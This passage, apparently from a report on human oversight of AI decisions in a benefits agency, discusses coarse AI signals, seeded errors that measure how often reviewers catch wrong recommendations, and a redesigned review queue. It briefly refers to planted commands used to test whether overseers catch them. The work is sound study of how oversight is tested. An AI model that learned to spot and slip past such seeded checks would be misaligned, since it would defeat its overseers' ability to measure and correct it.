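*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes giving reviewers less information instead of adding a warning. Suppose software puts an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 58 per cent, and a loan officer mistakenly refuses the loan because she reads too much doubt into that number. Telling her only that the chance was above 50 per cent might have prevented the mistake. With only two possible signals, doubtful cases look the same as clear ones, so people who misjudge probabilities have fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

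In their experiment, 150 loan specialists decided whether to approve simplified versions of real applications, and earned ten cents for each correct decision. Those who learned only whether the AI's score was above 50 per cent were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7 per cent faster than those who saw the exact score. Signals that divided the scores at 30 or 70 per cent did worse than the one at 50.

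The specialists had no useful information that the AI didn't already have, so following it was usually the best they could do, and the coarse signal encouraged that. Hallam, by contrast, knows about the clinic's receptionist, and the agency wants her to depart from the model when its evidence is bad. The experiment doesn't show that a coarse signal would help her do this, and it might make her follow the model more. A benefits recommendation is also already coarse, because it has only two values.

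### Seeded errors

An agency can plant errors in the queue to measure how many wrong recommendations its own reviewers catch, which the other remedies don't measure. Neely recommends this to any executive who counts human oversight as a safeguard, along with thresholds for when the machine has to defer.

Airport security uses the same principle in threat image projection, where an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether she caught it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has put posts with a known verdict into its review queues and temporarily barred reviewers who failed too many of these audits. Both examples show that organisations can run such tests during ordinary work, but they don't by themselves show that the tests make people check more carefully.

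Seeded errors might keep people checking for two reasons. First, they give reviewers more errors to find, so careful reading turns one up more often. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and the agency adds two seeded errors for every 100 real cases, Hallam meets about three times as many errors as before. Second, she finds out how well she did, which otherwise almost never happens. Cymek's experiment on shared monitoring supports individual feedback, but it did not test seeded errors in a review queue.

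### Measuring the catch rate

The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that reviewers reject, or 100 per cent minus the miss rate. If they catch 40 of 50, it is 80 per cent. Fifty cases are a small sample, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate (0.8), n is the number of seeded errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is 0.78 plus or minus 0.11, or about 67 to 89 per cent. If reviewers catch 160 of 200 seeded errors, the interval narrows to between 74 and 85 per cent.

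The agency should be cautious about ranking individual reviewers on such figures. If Hallam catches 40 of 50 seeded errors and Pereira catches 34, the confidence intervals for their catch rates overlap widely. At 21 minutes a case, a reviewer handles about 20 cases a day. If 2 per cent of these are seeded errors, collecting 50 results for one person takes about 125 working days. Results for the whole office arrive much sooner and are enough to show whether the review works.

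As with the miss rate, the catch rate means little unless the agency also counts the good recommendations that reviewers reject.

### Objections to seeded errors

Reviewers may game the tests by learning to recognise them or by warning each other. If every seeded file has a tidy scan and an applicant called Smith, Hallam will read those files closely and skim the rest. An agency can make this harder by basing the tests on old files, changing the identifying details and retiring each test after a few uses. It should be open about using tests and use the results mainly to improve the process, because people have more reason to cheat if their pay depends on the score.

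An agency can seed only errors it already knows about, and if these are easier to catch than the model's real errors, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers perform. Suppose 30 of the 50 seeded errors are wrong dates, of which reviewers catch 28, and 20 are overlooked documents, of which they catch 12. The catch rate is 80 per cent. But if four fifths of the model's real errors are overlooked documents and the rest are wrong dates, reviewers probably catch only about 67 per cent of all real errors. The agency should take its seeded errors from successful appeals and from samples of cases that someone has decided again without the model, and report the catch rate for each type of error.

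**Effects on real people.** If the agency tests Hallam by changing the recommendation in Brandt's live case and she approves it, he may be wrongly refused benefits. Anthropic's planted commands were harmless if approved, and a benefits agency needs a similar precaution. It could use copies of closed cases, with a test marker that reviewers can't see. The programs that print letters and make payments would skip any case with the marker. They should also raise an alarm if a marked case has a live application number, because a real applicant whose case was marked by mistake could otherwise get no answer.

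Reviewers also act outside the software. If Hallam doubts a medical form in a test file, she may phone the clinic about a patient who doesn't exist. Test files could instead list a contact number that reaches a colleague who knows about the exercise. The agency could then also see which reviewers would have called the clinic.

### Brandt's case in a redesigned queue

An agency could combine the more promising measures. In the table, the report from Brandt's specialist is on page 31 from the start, and the model again misses it and recommends refusal.

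| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallam gets the case under a lease that renews while she works | Reasoning about how the software works |
| 2 | She sees the file without the model's summary or recommendation, and records a decision | Trials with mixed results |
| 3 | She cites the pages that support her decision | Reasoning |
| 4 | The screen shows the recommendation, with links to the passages behind it | Trials of easily checked explanations, in other tasks |
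| 5 | A list shows that the model did not use the report on page 31 | Reasoning |
| 6 | Separate software warns her if the recommendation looks doubtful | One trial, with physicians |
| 7 | If her first decision differs from the recommendation, Pereira decides the case without seeing either | Mixed evidence for blind second readings, and reasoning for using them only here |
| 8 | The system checks the version, and the agency sends the letter | Reasoning about how the software works |
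| 9 | One case in 50 is a seeded error, and reviewers learn how they did | Laboratory evidence for individual feedback, and reasoning for the rest |

Step 7 is meant to address the problem found in the heart-sound study, in which people abandoned correct answers once they saw the AI's. If Hallam writes "award, page 31" and the model recommends a refusal, the case goes to Pereira even if Hallam then changes her mind. Pereira has no recommendation to defer to and has to open the medical reports himself.

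The design is weakest when Hallam skips page 31 on her first reading. Her decision then matches the wrong recommendation, and Pereira never sees the case. Only the list of unused documents and the warning could still stop the refusal, and they appear after she has made up her mind. The agency could also send Pereira every refusal in which a medical report went unused.

Hiding the recommendation also means that Hallam has to read every file in full, which takes 350 hours for 1,000 cases. Twenty seeded errors add 7 hours. If her first decision differs from the recommendation in 120 cases, Pereira's reviews add 42 hours. The total is about 400 hours. Under the earlier assumptions, requiring two approvals for every case would take about 656.

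None of these studies tested the whole combination, but a large agency could. It could randomly assign cases to the new screen or the old one and put 200 seeded errors in each group. If reviewers caught 80 per cent with the new screen and 70 per cent with the old, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement would run from about 2 to 18 points. At one seeded error in 50 cases, the test would take about 20,000 cases, so a small office would need years.
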